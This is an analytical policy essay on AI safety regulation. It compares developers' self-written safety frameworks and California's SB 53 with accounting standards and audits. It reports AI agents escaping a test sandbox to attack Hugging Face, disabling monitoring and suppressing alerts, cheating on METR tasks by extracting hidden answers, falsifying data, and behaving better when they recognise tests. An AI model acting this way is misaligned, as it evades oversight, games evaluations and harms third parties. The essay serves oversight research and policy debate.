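Just Security's *The Handover of AI Standard-Setting* argues that when a law uses general words and no public body makes them specific, the regulated company ends up doing so. The company documents what it took the law to require, and the first courts and regulators to consider the question are likely to start with those documents because nothing else is available. The article proposes testing a rule by whether a regulator can judge a company against something other than the company's own choices.

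Its examples come from other kinds of AI. Under the EU's AI Act, companies that sell high-risk systems, such as software for hiring or law enforcement, were supposed to certify them against technical standards from independent bodies. Those bodies missed their deadline in August 2025, so the companies worked out their own definitions. In the Netherlands, the tax authority used an algorithm to look for fraud in childcare benefits and wrongly accused about 26,000 families. A published standard for an acceptable error rate might have forced an earlier correction, but none existed.

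SB 53 does badly on this test by design. In the European case, companies filled a gap because the official standards were late, whereas California's legislators left the gap and told developers to fill it. A regulator can still compare a developer's conduct with its framework, which has some value, but a developer that makes weak promises and keeps them is in full compliance.

Defenders of SB 53 can reply that someone has to know what a public standard should contain before it can be written. Just Security cites American guidelines from 1978 that made a vague ban on discriminatory hiring more specific, including how to compare the pass rates of different groups and what difference counts as a problem. Federal agencies could write those guidelines because employers had pass rates to compare. There is no equally accepted way to measure whether the chance that a model helps a terrorist is low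 enough. The article concedes that having to write the standard themselves also burdens companies, since a court may later reject what they wrote. It recommends that lawyers and engineers draft rules together, so that regulators have enough shared vocabulary to challenge a company's self-assessment.

I find the criticism more convincing for the parts of a framework that a state could already specify. A state may not be able to define an acceptable risk of catastrophe, but it could require a minimum period of outside testing or a list of the tests a developer ran and abandoned. SB 53 leaves those choices to the developer as well.

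### Congress in December 2026

At the start of December 2026, the United States still had no comprehensive federal law on AI. The Trump administration had tried to hold back state laws through an executive order, a legislative framework and a proposed agency statement, but none of these was a statute, as Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) points out. SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it.

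The bill that bears most directly on the state laws is the FRONTIER Act, which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in the U.S. House in the summer. It would require developers to report incidents, assess safety continually and undergo independent audits. According to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), it would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict work on a model that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk". None of the three state laws grants a comparable emergency power.

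The original bill would also have barred states from imposing new risk transparency, audit and incident-reporting duties on developers. In November Trahan published an outline that would preserve stricter state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Obernolte had not agreed to her changes and that she may go ahead without him. The Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, which may help her, but a bill would still need President Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto.

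*Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) describes a panel in Washington on 1 December at which two of the three speakers doubted that Congress would pass a comprehensive law within a year. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator from Utah, said his state was considering mandatory audits but was unsure how to prevent conflicts of interest when companies choose and pay their auditors. Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade group, said legislators would first have to define what an AI audit measures and against what standard.

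## Have AI developers kept the standards they report on themselves?

Researchers and campaigners have compared AI developers' promises with what the developers publish. They have found some lapses that are hard to dispute. More often, the promise is too vague, or the published evidence too limited, for outsiders to disprove a developer's claim that it complied.

### Scores from public documents

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), by Jennifer Wang, Kayla Huang, Kevin Klyman and Rishi Bommasani, scored what 16 companies had disclosed against a detailed rubric based on the White House commitments. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was just over 50%. The companies did worst on their promise to protect their models from theft, with an average of 17% and 11 companies scoring zero.

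A zero means that the researchers found no public evidence of how a company protected its models. The company may still have protected them, and companies have good reasons to say little about their security. A company that published a good description of safeguards it no longer maintained would score higher than one that maintained its safeguards but published nothing about them.

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, publishes an index in which outside experts grade developers. The experts use public information and the companies' answers to a questionnaire. The December 2025 edition covered eight companies, and Anthropic and OpenAI received the highest grade, a C+. The experts also grade companies on things they never promised to do, so a low grade isn't evidence of a broken promise.

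It is easier to check whether a company that signed the Seoul commitments has published a safety framework than whether it follows one. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* cites the International AI Safety Report 2026, which counted 12 developers that published or updated frameworks in 2025. That report also found that outsiders had done little to assess whether developers comply. Elon Musk's xAI published a draft made up largely of placeholders in February 2025 and a fuller version in August, six months after its own deadline.

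Gallagher's article is the Midas Project's own account of its work. The group is a watchdog that tracks changes to developers' safety policies and alleges violations of them. It wants stricter rules, so it is not neutral, but most of its allegations concern public documents.

### Google's model cards

Google had promised the White House that it would publish reports on significant new models. It released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public in late March 2025 but published the model card, its version of a system card, about three weeks later. Anyone could confirm the delay by comparing the two dates. Google said the first release was experimental. In August, 60 British politicians signed an open letter accusing the company of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google replied that it was keeping those commitments and that outsiders had tested the model.

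A dispute over Google's February 2026 update to Deep Think, a mode of its Gemini 3 model meant for hard problems, was harder to settle from outside. The updated mode scored 84.6% on a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. The comparison exaggerates the improvement because Deep Think uses more computing time on each problem. But Google promises in its safety framework to run new evaluations when an update brings "a material increase in performance", and this looked like one.

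When the Midas Project asked about new evaluations, a Google spokesperson said that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied. The spokesperson later said that Google had run more safety evaluations and that these confirmed the model was safe to launch. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. Gallagher infers that Deep Think had been running on Gemini 3.1 Pro all along.

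If she is right, the first answer was wrong, and for seven days the public used a new model for which Google had published no evaluation. The second answer could still be true, since Google may have tested the model properly without publishing the results, but outsiders can't tell whether it did.

### xAI's 50% limit

xAI's August 2025 framework included a precise threshold. The company would not deploy a model that lied more than 50% of the time on MASK, a test of whether models stay honest under pressure. One week later, according to Gallagher, it released Grok Code Fast 1, which had scored 71.9%.

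xAI's justification was that the model was designed for coding, so the threshold did not apply. Gallagher answers that the risk of losing control is arguably greater with models that carry out tasks by themselves. xAI later released another model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, with a score of 49%. A result one point below the limit invites suspicion, much like a lease that covers 73% of a machine's life, but it does not show that xAI aimed for it.

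The limit was a number, so it was clear whether the first model exceeded it, but xAI argued about whether the limit applied to that model. Banks had made a similar argument about their Greek bonds.

### "In conjunction with"

OpenAI also relied on a condition when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, in February 2026. It was the first model OpenAI rated High for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework. At that level, the framework requires special safeguards meant to stop a model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it can do (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had released the model without these safeguards and had thereby broken SB 53, which requires developers to follow their own frameworks.

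OpenAI said it was confident it had complied. It read the framework as requiring the extra safeguards only when a model has high cyber capability "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. It believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked that autonomy. It conceded that the wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the intent in the system card it published with the model.

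Several critics found the wording clear. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, wrote that OpenAI seemed to be blaming the wording instead of admitting that it hadn't followed its plan. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI should in any case have clarified the framework before the release.

A court could decide what the clause means by reading it, but deciding whether the model had long-range autonomy would be harder, because OpenAI says it has no definitive way to measure this. OpenAI used substitute tests, and its experts, including its internal Safety Advisory Group, confirmed the result. The Midas Project countered that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already led the world on benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. Even if OpenAI lost the argument about the wording, it could still say the model fell outside the clause, and a judge would have no agreed test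 to show otherwise.

OpenAI disclosed its interpretation. According to Gallagher, OpenAI announces in the system card's introduction that it is activating the associated safeguards, and acknowledges on page 29 that its measures may not appear to meet the framework's standard. Some companies in Cairns's surveys similarly claimed to comply with IAS and listed their exceptions further on. Those companies' auditors could at least have objected before the accounts came out, but no independent body could rule on OpenAI's interpretation before the release. The California attorney general's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

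### The missing risk tiers

In May 2026 OpenAI published a second safety document, the Frontier Governance Framework, to meet its duties under SB 53 and the European code of practice. It defines four categories of risk and, for most of them, three tiers of increasing danger. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that none of OpenAI's major releases since then came with a tier in any category. These were the GPT-5.6 preview in June, GPT-5.6 in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. The Midas Project counted at least three violations of SB 53 during the year.

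OpenAI again said it was confident it complied. It had published evaluations of GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 under the older Preparedness Framework, which it described as the foundation of its approach. It said the new document explains how its practices correspond to legal requirements.

This is a fair answer for some of the risks, because the two frameworks overlap.

| Risk category in the new framework | Closest result under the Preparedness Framework |
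|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | The cybersecurity rating. "Critical", which OpenAI gave Astra, resembles tier 3 |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | The biological and chemical rating. "High" and tier 2 use nearly the same words |
| Harmful manipulation | None |
| Loss of control | Only the rating for AI self-improvement, which covers part of the risk |

The omission matters most for loss of control, because the Preparedness Framework does not assess that risk as a whole and OpenAI's agents had escaped a test environment that summer.

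Whether OpenAI broke a promise depends partly on cautious wording in its *Frontier Governance Framework*. The company undertakes to estimate risks with tiers "where appropriate and practicable", and it calls its approach to manipulation and most of its tiers for loss of control exploratory. But it also says that it reviews the tiers for each category when it decides whether to accept the remaining risk. If it did this for Astra, it could have summarised the results in the system card. Otherwise, it seems to have skipped a step in its own process, unless it considered the step impracticable. An investigator with a subpoena could find out which happened.

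Assigning the right tier would be difficult even for an honest developer. OpenAI describes a tier 2 model for loss of control as one that can reliably evade detection across a variety of evaluation methods. At tier 3, people can no longer rely on monitoring to rule out that the model has escaped their control. A model at either tier might therefore pass the tests meant to identify it. OpenAI acknowledges that its evaluations measure only proxies for risk and that the final decision is a "holistic judgment".

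### One policy for the law and another for everything else

OpenAI designed the Frontier Governance Framework to meet "baseline legal requirements", while its Preparedness Framework also covers practices that go beyond them.

Anthropic also split its commitments between two documents. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, set out what the company would do as its models reached certain levels of capability. Shortly before SB 53 took effect, the company published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy the law. Gallagher describes this document as much thinner, with risk tiers but no binding safeguards attached to them. She concludes that the law holds Anthropic only to vague promises and not to its detailed ones.

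That is her interpretation, and a company can have an innocent reason for keeping two documents, since a law and an internal policy may define the same risk differently. But one would also expect developers to separate the documents under SB 53, because the law rewards them for promising little. Gallagher writes that an auditor who checked Anthropic against the compliance framework would probably find that it had complied.

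### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

In earlier versions of its scaling policy, Anthropic promised to pause development if a model became dangerous enough to need certain safeguards and the company could not provide them. It dropped that promise in version 3.0, published in February 2026.

Anthropic openly replaced its old policy and gave reasons, which is different from breaking it. The company would have broken the policy if it had reached the threshold without the safeguards and carried on training. Even Gallagher, who is very critical of the decision, treats it as a change to the rules rather than a failure to follow them. Customers and employees could see what the company no longer promised and respond.

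Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, told *TIME* that the company could not make commitments alone while competitors were "blazing ahead". Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, gave another reason. He said the policy had created "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that Anthropic's models lacked the capabilities that would trigger its requirements. He did not think the company had made unreasonable decisions as a result.

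His point applies to any strict promise that depends on the judgement of the company that made it. Suppose a developer will lose $2 billion if its own staff conclude that a model has crossed a threshold, and the tests are inconclusive. The staff have a strong reason to conclude that it hasn't. The tax preparers in Cuccia's experiment responded to a demanding standard in much the same way. The people who run the tests may therefore answer more honestly under a softer promise, although it also requires the company to do less when they find that a model has crossed the threshold.

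Changing a promise openly can still disappoint people who relied on it. Anthropic withdrew its pledge to pause because of commercial pressure that the pledge was meant to withstand. Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht predicted in July 2024 that companies would discard such policies once they became inconvenient.

### Promises that developers kept

Developers have also followed their frameworks when doing so was a burden. In May 2025, Anthropic applied stricter security and more filtering to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model would help people make biological or chemical weapons. Its policy at the time required this precaution, though nobody outside the company could have proved that the model needed it.

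OpenAI writes in its Frontier Governance Framework that it has also treated models as crossing a threshold when it had no direct evidence that they had but could not rule it out. It rated GPT-5.3-Codex High and Astra Critical for cybersecurity, although both ratings brought further obligations and unwelcome questions. The ratings also had some commercial value because they showed customers that the models were unusually capable.

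Nobody has counted how many promises developers keep. Tests that developers carry out on time don't make the news, so a watchdog's list of failures makes the record look worse than it is. But the list also misses breaches that leave no public trace.

Most of the promises that outsiders know AI developers have kept concern the ratings and safeguards that developers announce when they release a model. Until the summer of 2026, outsiders knew much less about how developers treated unreleased models.

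### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of experimental models, some of its AI agents (programs that use a model to carry out tasks with little human direction) escaped an environment meant to isolate them from the internet. About 700 of them attacked Hugging Face over roughly two and a half days. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that, according to Hugging Face, the agents seemed to be after the answers to a cybersecurity test and had accessed five customer datasets.

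OpenAI had told the public that it monitored its models closely and tested them in secure environments. By its own account, it learned that it had lost control only days later, when Hugging Face told it. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI also admitted it had not monitored its agents in ways its own researchers considered important.

Before the attack, outsiders could not check what OpenAI said about its internal tests. They learned of the escape because the agents harmed another company, which noticed. The FSA had learned of Citigroup's bond trades in much the same way. An escape that harmed nobody outside OpenAI might have stayed secret, or OpenAI might not have noticed it either.

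More cases came to light once people started looking. Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* reports that OpenAI and other developers disclosed a series of further escapes, often weeks or months after they happened, and in some cases only after independent researchers had discovered them. On 16 September OpenAI published a framework for disclosing such incidents and promised to lean towards openness "even when significance is uncertain".

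OpenAI notes in the Frontier Governance Framework that its information security program follows several international standards and undergoes outside evaluations. Such evaluations can establish that a company controls access to its systems and keeps logs. California alleged in a lawsuit filed in November that a swarm of OpenAI's own agents gained administrator-level access to critical OpenAI systems. If so, the evaluations did not prevent it.

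### California's lawsuit

In September, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced a formal investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and at the end of the month he subpoenaed OpenAI for evidence. His office said in *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) that it was also monitoring the AI industry's compliance with California law. On 16 November he sued, in what Reuters describes as the first case by a state over the attacks.

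*Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, from the California Attorney General's Office, cites two older laws in its caption. The Unfair Competition Law bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The other law deals with public nuisances, meaning conduct that harms a community or a considerable number of people.

OpenAI told the public that it ran its experiments under strict control and constant oversight. California alleges that these safety assurances were misleading. According to the state, the company removed protections from its models during testing, and in the weeks before the attack it ignored or missed signs that agents had already escaped. The state also alleges that OpenAI did not follow its own internal policies and continued despite having evidence that its safeguards were insufficient.

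The state also accuses OpenAI of obstructing the investigation. It says OpenAI answered its subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders, and refused to give detailed information about all the incidents it knew of. NPR adds that the state accuses OpenAI of discouraging employees from speaking up about safety.

OpenAI disputes this account. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the suit appears to single out the company over a problem every major AI developer has identified. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) quotes him as saying that OpenAI has published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and engaged constructively with the attorney general. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*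 reports that the company called the attack a "warning shot" and promised to spend more on intervening quickly when models misbehave.

IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* notes that no court has ruled on any of the allegations. Pusateri is right that OpenAI is not alone, since Anthropic and Meta have also said their systems hacked into places they shouldn't have. That is a reasonable objection to singling out OpenAI, but it does not rebut the claim that OpenAI's own assurances were untrue.

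### More than 80 incidents

According to the state, OpenAI told investigators that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Xinhua reports that the company had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents.

The gap may have innocent explanations. The 80 incidents are not 80 confirmed cyberattacks, and a company may use a broader definition when it answers investigators than when it informs the public. Some incidents may have been trivial, and OpenAI may have been studying others before it disclosed them. Still, if both figures cover the same kind of event, the public knew of about a third. California sued less than seven weeks after the subpoena was issued. The state says OpenAI was uncooperative, but it still obtained the larger figure, which OpenAI had not disclosed voluntarily.

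The true total could be higher than 80, because a developer can't report an escape that its monitoring missed. Associated Press reports that in October OpenAI disclosed that agents it used internally had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. A month later, OpenAI published research finding that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable. According to Johnson (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree*, the research group METR has told Congress that many developers rely mainly on other AI systems to watch the models they test, or restrain the models through written instructions.

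Under the Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI's staff also investigate the incidents the company finds and decide which ones meet the legal criteria for reporting to an authority. Bonta's office has publicly asked anyone with relevant information to come forward, which suggests it does not expect to learn everything from OpenAI.

### What a court would have to decide

The claim about misleading assurances is easier to judge. If OpenAI said it watched its experiments constantly and its logs show that nobody was watching, the court can compare the statement with the logs without deciding how much monitoring is enough. A vaguer assurance, such as that the safeguards were "appropriate", would give OpenAI more room to argue.

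The nuisance claim is harder to judge. California argues that the potential harm from unsafe testing outweighs its social value, so a judge may have to weigh the two. Nobody had told OpenAI beforehand how they should be weighed, so the court would be applying a standard in Kaplow's sense.

The fines California is seeking are small, at $2,500 from each of two defendants for each proven violation. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by both defendants, the fines would total $400,000. The total could be far larger if the court counted every misleading statement or every customer who was misled. OpenAI probably has more to fear from the other remedies. The state wants the company to give up any profits from the violations, and it wants a court order governing how OpenAI tests its models. If OpenAI broke that order, a judge could punish it without first deciding what the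 general law required.

### New York City's hiring law

OpenAI's critics could point to a publicly known attack. In July 2023, New York City began enforcing a law on software that screens job applicants or candidates for promotion, but it had no such public evidence to rely on. Employers that use the software must have an independent auditor check it for bias every year, publish a summary of the results and notify applicants.

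For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers to test what an applicant could find. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants.

The other employers did not necessarily break the law. Some presumably did not use such software. Others could decide that the law did not apply to them, because it covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" human judgement. If a recruiter sees the software's ranking and then makes her own choice, the employer can argue that the tool did not substantially assist her. The law is fairly precise about what an audit must calculate, but the employer decides privately whether it needs one. An applicant who finds no audit on a company's website can't tell whether the company is exempt or in breach, which is why the researchers called the result "null compliance".

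The law also sets no limit on how biased a tool may be. An employer that publishes bad results still meets the audit requirement, but those results may become evidence in lawsuits under other discrimination laws. Employers with bad results therefore have a reason to conclude that the law does not cover their tools.

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection is responsible for enforcing the law, but it relied mostly on complaints. Applicants rejected by a program rarely know that the program exists, and the department received only two complaints about such tools in the law's first two years. The state comptroller's office, which audits public bodies, reviewed the department's work in a December 2025 report. Its staff made test calls to the city's helpline about these tools, and three-quarters of them did not reach the right place.

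The department had also looked at 32 companies itself and found one case of non-compliance. The comptroller's auditors examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases.

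## Where does the comparison with accounting hold, and where does it break?

A listed company can't privately exempt itself from an audit the way a New York employer could decide that the hiring law did not apply to it. Several people have proposed building institutions for AI like those in accounting.

### The case for copying accounting

In *You Can't Regulate What You Don't Understand* (2023), the technology publisher Tim O'Reilly complained that companies promised to "avoid unfair bias" without giving details. He asked readers to imagine accounting standards that required companies to reflect their true financial condition but left them to work out what that meant. The FASB instead specifies what American accounts must contain in "excruciating detail". O'Reilly wanted AI to have its own standards body, regulators and auditors.

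He also suggested that the standards could come from developers' own practices. Medieval merchants developed bookkeeping to manage their own ventures, and regulators made it compulsory much later. AI developers already measure and test their models, so regulators could make them disclose those measurements regularly and then require the methods that work best. This is a good answer to the objection that nobody outside the companies knows enough to write a standard. But a merchant who kept misleading books mostly misled himself. A developer has the same reason to measure honestly whether its model works, but less reason to measure harm to strangers.

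NTIA's *Financial Assurance* (2024), part of a report by the US telecommunications agency, calls the financial system an "obvious referent" for AI. Private experts do much of that system's technical work under public supervision. The SEC decides whether to recognise the FASB's standards, and it approves the PCAOB's rules and budget. For AI, public commenters suggested a board like the PCAOB to train auditors and settle conflicts of interest. They also suggested that listed companies assess their controls over AI risk every year and have an auditor attest to the result. PwC, which could expect to sell such audits, called financial reporting the "gold standard".

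*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) compares system cards to financial statements, and a developer's safety and security measures to the internal controls that financial auditors assess. It also acknowledges that audits have a weak record of detecting deliberate fraud, and that Enron paid its auditor $27 million for consulting alongside $25 million for the audit.

### The same incentives

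The comparison best explains why regulated parties behave as they do. An AI developer knows more about its models than any outsider, interprets its own framework, and gains from reading a requirement in its own favor. The same was true of companies that charged goodwill to reserves and still claimed to follow IAS. When OpenAI decided that a safeguard applied only to models with long-range autonomy, it did what a finance department does when it decides that a lease is not a debt.

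Outside checkers can also depend on the company they check. METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI had to approve what METR published. METR understood the review as a check for confidential material and changed none of its conclusions. But it pointed out that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions that relied on non-public information, so the public should not treat the evaluation as formal oversight. A listed company also chooses its auditor, but it can't keep an unfavourable opinion out of its annual report.

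### Books that have to balance

Suppose a company starts the year with $10 million in cash and no unpaid invoices. It reports sales of $60 million, collects $50 million of that from customers, and pays out $45 million. It should end the year with $15 million in the bank and $10 million owed by customers. An auditor can ask the bank about the first figure and the customers about the second. If the company invents $5 million of sales, it must also invent cash or a customer's debt, and an outsider can contradict either. Wirecard made a false claim of this kind when it reported €1.9 billion in cash that it didn't have.

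Accounts also contain estimates, and profit depends on conventions, as Daimler's results under German and American accounting rules showed. But both sets of results were based on the same receipts and payments, and an accountant could list the adjustments between them.

Safety has no such underlying record and no agreed unit. A company can add its pension debt to its bank loans because both are in dollars. Nobody knows how to add the chance that a model helps a terrorist to the chance that it escapes its developer's control, so developers describe risk in words. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 rates the risk that the model acts against its developer's intentions as "very low", but higher than for earlier Sonnet models.

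Even a ranking can be hard to interpret. *Section 4a*, an online summary of Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos Preview, quotes the company as calling the model both its best-aligned and probably the one with the greatest alignment-related risk. Both can be true, because if a model misbehaves half as often as its predecessor but does ten times as much damage each time, the expected harm is five times as high. But nobody has reliable figures for that calculation for a real model.

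### One model, three measurements

METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol shows how far apart honest measurements can be. METR tried to estimate the model's 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes half the time. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, METR used more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day.

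The model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested in the same setup. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The estimate depended on how METR scored such attempts.

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure, METR's usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
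| Counted as success | Over 270 hours | Not reported |

The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest, and 11,400 hours is more than five years of full-time work. METR did not consider any of the estimates robust. It had also nearly run out of hard tasks. According to The Decoder, only five of its 228 tasks were meant to take 16 hours or more. For the less capable GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR got a much narrower range of 75 to 350 minutes.

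A standards body could settle the scoring by requiring everyone to count cheating as failure. As O'Reilly argues, a common method would make developers easier to compare. But it would not make 11.3 hours a good measure of what the model can do, and someone worried about dangerous models may care most about what those models achieve when they ignore the rules. Two accountants who classify a lease differently can still agree that its payments are worth $890,000, whereas METR could not settle on a single figure for the capability it was measuring.

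METR still concluded that the model would not enable fully automated AI research, based on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other test scores. This judgement was reasonable, but OpenAI, the model's developer, had supplied those scores. The judgement also covered only capability, which is one part of safety.

### Models that recognise a test

Unlike the stock an auditor counts in a warehouse, an AI model may act differently when it recognises a test. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it’s being tested* quotes Anthropic's finding that the model recognised many of its alignment tests as tests and then generally behaved "unusually well".

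Researchers have tried to find out whether models behave well because they recognise a test. *Value Leakage* (2026), a study of how models' own values bias their answers, added a sentence to each prompt saying it was part of an evaluation. Bias fell sharply in almost all the models tested this way. However, most models in the study showed little sign of suspecting a test when they weren't told about one, so announcing the test may exaggerate the problem.

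Anthropic suppressed Claude Opus 4.6's internal representations of being in a test. Some kinds of misbehaviour, such as cooperating with harmful instructions, increased modestly, and little changed elsewhere, according to results the blogger thezvi quotes in *Claude Opus 4.6*. Anthropic suggested that suspecting a test might be one way the model spots attempts at misuse, in which case the model would also do this in ordinary use.

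Other results are mixed. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites one study in which the effect varied in size and direction between models, and another that found at most small effects on the answers of openly available reasoning models. Nobody can yet give a general figure for how much a safety test overstates good behaviour.

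Developers usually measure this awareness by counting how often a model mentions a test in its written reasoning. Donnelly and colleagues report in their survey that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, found a problem with that method. Claude Opus 4.5 mentioned being in a test in 11.0% of cases and its successor, Opus 4.6, in only 2.3%. But when the institute asked afterwards, Opus 4.5 identified 12.5% of the tests and Opus 4.6 45.5%. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) also found that all six models it examined distinguished internally between test prompts and ordinary ones.

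The problem has already limited what outside testers can conclude. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes results from Apollo Research, which tests models for deception and sabotage. Astra mentioned being tested in 41.1% of samples at one level of reasoning effort and 50.6% at the highest. Apollo had little time to investigate and concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence for or against the model's alignment.

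KPMG's staff had a similar advantage when they learned which audits the PCAOB would inspect. The PCAOB can respond by guarding its list better, but an AI tester has a harder job because the model may be able to tell from the test itself that it is being tested.

### When the truth comes out

Large overstatements of profit usually get harder to sustain. Over a company's whole life, leaving aside dealings with its owners, its total profit must equal the cash it takes in minus the cash it pays out. If it overstates this year's profit by $30 million, it must report $30 million less later or keep falsifying its accounts, and meanwhile it has to pay its staff and lenders in real cash. A growing company can hide the gap for years, and small overstatements may never be discovered.

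A developer that underestimates a rare catastrophe may see nothing wrong until it happens. Suppose the annual chance of a catastrophe is either 1% or 0.1%, and both seem equally likely at first. Ten years without a catastrophe would raise the probability that the lower figure is right from 50% to only about 52%. The same blogger, thezvi, argues in *Claude Opus 4.8* that people wrongly lower their estimate of the risk because no disaster has happened yet, even while more capable models may be raising the actual risk.

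In AI safety, smaller incidents can provide feedback before a catastrophe. Brundage and his colleagues note that engineers in fields such as aviation and nuclear power study near misses because these often precede serious accidents. The attack on Hugging Face and the other escapes that OpenAI reported to California are warnings of this kind.

A fall in the number of AI incidents would be harder to interpret than a fall in accounting errors. METR found it reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating and concealment were fairly obvious, because this suggested that OpenAI would notice something worse. It said it could become more concerned if later models misbehaved much less, since they might have learned to evade detection. An auditor who finds fewer errors than last year may also suspect a well-hidden fraud, but can still check the bank balance.

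### Few firms, new auditors and fast change

The main study of IFRS enforcement covered companies in 56 countries, whereas only 12 AI developers published or updated safety frameworks in 2025. Researchers can't divide a dozen companies into large comparison groups, and one unusual company could change the average. An audit firm that specialised in AI developers would also have few possible clients and could not easily afford to lose one.

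Financial auditors have had much longer than AI evaluators to learn from their mistakes. Brundage and colleagues trace the modern profession to the 19th century, when investors were sending large sums abroad, notably to American railways. Since then, auditors have developed shared ways to weigh evidence, handle conflicts of interest and distinguish error from fraud. The regulatory conversations that Julia Black describes depend on this kind of shared background. Independent AI evaluation still relies on a few specialist groups, such as METR and Apollo, and on government bodies in the United States and Britain.

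Outside testers' access is often brief. Apollo had three days to test Astra, including two with high-volume access. PCAOB inspectors spend months at each of the Big Four, although they examine a whole firm rather than a single product.

AI also changes too fast for its standards to settle. The American lease thresholds of 1976 remained in use for decades. METR could still get a usable measurement of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max from its collection of tasks in late 2025, but not of GPT-5.6 Sol the following June. Brundage and his colleagues warn that an audit of an AI system can become misleading within days or weeks, because developers keep changing the model and the software around it. Accounts go out of date too, but an auditor can usually apply much the same methods the next year.

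### What is easier to check in AI

Some of these differences make oversight easier. There are so few leading developers that a regulator could examine every one each year, whereas Germany's accounting panel reviewed about 15% of listed companies. The chance of examination, *p*, could be close to 1 without a very large agency.

Testers can also repeat an experiment thousands of times. Apollo gave Astra a simulated research task 10,000 times, and the model falsified data in 17 runs, or 0.17%. If Apollo had stopped after 100 runs, it would have had about an 84% chance of seeing no falsification. In another 20,000 runs, the prompt explained the harm inaccurate data would cause, and Astra produced no false labels.

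The UK institute also varied the instructions for a simulated cybersecurity task. Astra attacked targets on the simulated internet in 60 of 499 runs when its instructions didn't say whether internet access was allowed, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. Accounting researchers have to ask executives what they would do with an invented lease, but AI testers can rerun the same model that customers will use. The institute cautioned that Astra often considered whether its surroundings were simulated, and said it did not yet know how much this had affected the results. Thousands of runs can measure a model's behavior in a test precisely without showing how it behaves elsewhere.

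AI developers' computers can log their activity in detail. Brundage and his colleagues suggest that auditors compare the computing power a developer declares with the amount in its logs. Suppose a developer runs 10,000 chips continuously for 30 days, which gives 7.2 million chip-hours. If its declared training, testing and customer use add up to 6.5 million, an auditor can ask what happened to the other 700,000. Invoices from a cloud provider could serve as an outside check, as bank statements do in a financial audit. This is the closest AI comes to books that have to balance, and it could expose an undeclared training run. It couldn't show whether the resulting model was safe, and the logs need protection from AI agents that can disable monitoring.

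### Which accounting findings carry over

The findings about incentives carry over better than those about the effects of enforcement.

| Finding in accounting | Does it apply to AI safety? |
|---|---|
| Companies claimed to comply with standards while departing from them | Yes, because developers have similar private information and similar reasons to claim compliance. The share of companies that did so does not carry over |
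| Companies designed deals around precise rules and interpreted vague ones generously | Yes, and disputes over developers' frameworks already show generous interpretation |
| Auditors did better work where PCAOB inspectors had access | Partly. Inspectors could check promises that leave records, such as running a test or reporting an incident |
| Executives were sometimes more cautious under a vague standard | Only if they expect a regulator or court to question them and be able to reach a conclusion |
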